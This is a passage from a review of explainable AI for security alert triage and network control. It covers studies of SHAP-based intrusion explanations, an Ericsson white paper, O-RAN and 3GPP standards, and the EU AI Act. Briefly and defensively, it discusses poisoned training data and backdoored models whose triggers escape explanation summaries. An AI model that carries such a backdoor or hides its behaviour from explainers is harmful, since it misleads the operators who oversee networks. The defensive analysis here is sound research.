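*ContextBuddy* is closer to the radio case because its participants used SHAP values to judge network intrusion alerts. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, built an assistant that picks the features most relevant to each alert. They tested it with 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detector. Participants saw all the features in one condition and only the assistant's picks in another. Both conditions also showed SHAP values for and against each type of attack.

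| The model's output | Correct with all features | Correct with the picked features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Correct all-clear | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| False alarm | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Missed attack | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| All four | 34 of 52 | 45 of 52 |

With all the features on screen, every participant accepted the false alarm. Seven of the 11 extra correct decisions came from that one alert. Participants also took 142 seconds per alert with the better display, instead of 187. Their stated trust in the explanations fell slightly, from 5.23 to 4.95, so an evaluation based only on trust would have favoured the worse display.

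In a third condition, participants could switch between the picked features and the full set. Accuracy fell back to 65.4%, and again nobody recognised the false alarm. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have played a part. Every condition included SHAP values, so the study cannot show whether they helped or harmed. It does show that shortening an explanation can improve decisions, at least for beginners. An operator's engineers know their network better and might ignore irrelevant features without help.

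### Four ways to explain the same alert

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026), who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared four styles of explanation. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts, four per style. Every alert came with an AI recommendation.

| Style | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Stated trust, 0 to 100 |
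|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 54.2 |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 62.7 |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 s | 77.9 |

In this study, trust and accuracy rose together. The difference between the last two styles was not statistically significant. The paper's last measure, labelled "trust calibration", is the score on a trust questionnaire. Calibration would mean that people trust correct recommendations more than wrong ones, but the published results do not report trust separately for the two. The study also had no group without explanations.

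Beginners sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically. The evidence supports making the "what would have changed" view the main style for junior analysts, with written reasons as a second step, which is the reverse of what Rajhans recommends. That view is also the closest to the replacement check described earlier. It took about 4.5 seconds longer per alert than written reasons, which is acceptable for an alarm that could lead to blocking a partner's cell.

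Other work relies on participants' self-reports. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) tested an intrusion detector with SHAP explanations on 15 participants. A later study is planned to measure how much people rely on the explanations. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), few experiments have examined how trust signals change analysts' decisions.

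### Right decisions with wrong reasons

Analysts also struggle to explain their own decisions. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts in one European security centre six real cases from their own systems. Using their usual tools and no AI, the analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was genuine and write down why.

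The analysts decided correctly in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%, but fewer than four in ten of their written explanations named the actual cause. In one case, harmless developer traffic had triggered the alarm. Eleven analysts recognised it as harmless, but only one could explain why. Experience and confidence did not predict who explained well. Many analysts complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the database of company devices.

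This gives a useful baseline for judging AI explanations. An imperfect explainer could still be better than a tired analyst's written reasons, though an operator that wants to exclude a partner's cell needs sound reasons. The study also suggests that experiments should score decisions and reasons separately, because an engineer who correctly suspects an attack but blames the wrong reading would restore the wrong data. However, the study did not test whether an explainer would have helped, and its sample was narrow, with 12 people in one centre.

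### What analysts say they want

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) surveyed 248 analysts and interviewed 24 for *Too Much to Trust?* The interviewees wanted a short summary, the evidence for the alarm and the next steps. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions while handling a live alarm. The more senior analysts wanted the model's details later, during the investigation.

Participants said they were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and came with evidence. The study did not measure their actual decisions, but a vendor with a scaffolded model would exploit this attitude. Rastogi and colleagues also mention a simulation in which adaptive explanations cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. They do not give the number of participants, so the result is weak evidence.

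Explanations also take time to check. A researcher named Singh found in 32 interviews with security professionals that AI leaves analysts with fewer alerts but more supporting material to check for each one. The University at Buffalo's summary of the work, *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, calls this "explanation load". The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that explanations help most when they fit into the tools analysts already use. For a RIC, that would mean showing the suspicious reading next to the base station's log, which the engineer has to consult anyway.

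### What vendors report using

*Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (June 2026), a white paper from Ericsson, is the most detailed recent industry account. Ericsson sells network equipment and AI software, so the paper is a vendor's view of its own products.

Ericsson describes an agent that saves energy by switching antennas on and off. Before deployment, engineers used SHAP to check that the agent relied on sensible readings. After deployment in a customer's network, they used a method called Autonomous Policy Explanations, which answers questions about the agent's past behaviour. Asked when it activates an antenna, the method gives conditions with percentages:

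- Throughput on frequency layer 2 is low (86%).
- Use of layers 1 and 3 is high, and throughput on layer 2 is low (67%).

Ericsson does not explain the percentages. They could be the share of past activations in which the condition held, or the share of times the agent activated an antenna when the condition held. An engineer needs to know which to judge whether a new activation is unusual. The answers also summarise recorded behaviour, so a backdoor would not appear in them until its trigger had been used.

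Ericsson says the explanations won the customer's trust for the move from the simulator to the live network. The white paper includes no measurement of that trust and no statement from the customer's engineers about how they used the explanations. Ericsson also mentions explainers for choosing antenna tilt and for predicting when a slice will miss its agreed targets.

Explainers play almost no part in the paper's discussion of attacks. Ericsson lists poisoning, evasion and model theft, and proposes to defend against them with access control, training on altered inputs, and tests of how the output responds to controlled changes. One such test changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. Ericsson concludes that explainability can support security, but gives no case where it did. None of the studies, prototypes and industry accounts described here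 reports an explainer catching an attack on a model in a live network.

Vendors also disagree less than expected about where people belong in network control. In *Landing AI on Networks* (2022), Rossi and Zhang, two Huawei researchers, argued that AI should replace people in the fast control loop but not in the slow one. This fits the time limits of the near-real-time RIC. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey with co-authors at Ericsson, still lists explainability and the move from offline tests to live networks among the open problems.

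### Standards for open networks

In *Open or not open* (2022), Klement, Katzenbeisser and colleagues found wide security gaps in the O-RAN specifications, which they attributed partly to the O-RAN Alliance's practice of mainly issuing guidelines. The Alliance's security group has since added requirements, and its threat model includes poisoned training data and altered models. A vendor can satisfy all the access controls that Gajjar and colleagues listed without explaining anything its xApp does.

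3GPP, which writes the 5G standards, has a specification for managing machine learning models, TS 28.105. It covers training, testing, deploying and running a model, which gives an operator a place to record model versions. That record matters for explanations because attributions from two versions of a model are not directly comparable.

In 2023, ETSI, the European telecom standards organisation, published a report on the explicability and transparency of AI. It recommends that developers document a system's purpose, the sources of its data and who is responsible for it, and covers evidence about the running system separately. Such records could help an operator trace a poisoned dataset to its supplier. The documentation recommendations do not include a minimum score for an explainer.

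### The EU AI Act and network control

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Three of them bear on explanations and attacks:

- Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret and use the output properly.
- Article 14 requires human oversight, and asks that the people in charge stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. The Microsoft trial measured this tendency.
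- Article 15 requires protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, where appropriate.

None of these articles sets a minimum for fidelity, stability or any other measure of explanation quality. Article 15 also does not require an explainer for protection, so a detector without one could satisfy it.

Whether the duties apply to a RIC depends on what the application does. High-risk uses include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, and public communications networks are digital infrastructure under EU law. The Act's introduction limits these components to systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health, safety and property, and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A traffic-steering or slicing xApp would therefore probably not be high-risk, and neither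 would an intrusion detector and its explainer.

Even if a network system counted as high-risk, customers would have no right to an explanation of a decision about them. Article 86 creates that right for most high-risk uses but exempts critical infrastructure. The transparency rules in Article 50 cover chatbots and generated media, so they don't apply to an xApp that moves phones between cells.

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Ericsson wrote in June 2026 that provisions were coming into force while guidelines and harmonised standards were still emerging. Those standards could eventually let auditors test whether a system is transparent enough.

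An operator can already write a test into its contract with an xApp vendor, much as Roy and colleagues expect faithfulness to become a term of slice agreements. Because the computed scores have weaknesses, a useful clause would require testing with known tampering and give the operator the right to run its own inputs through the model.
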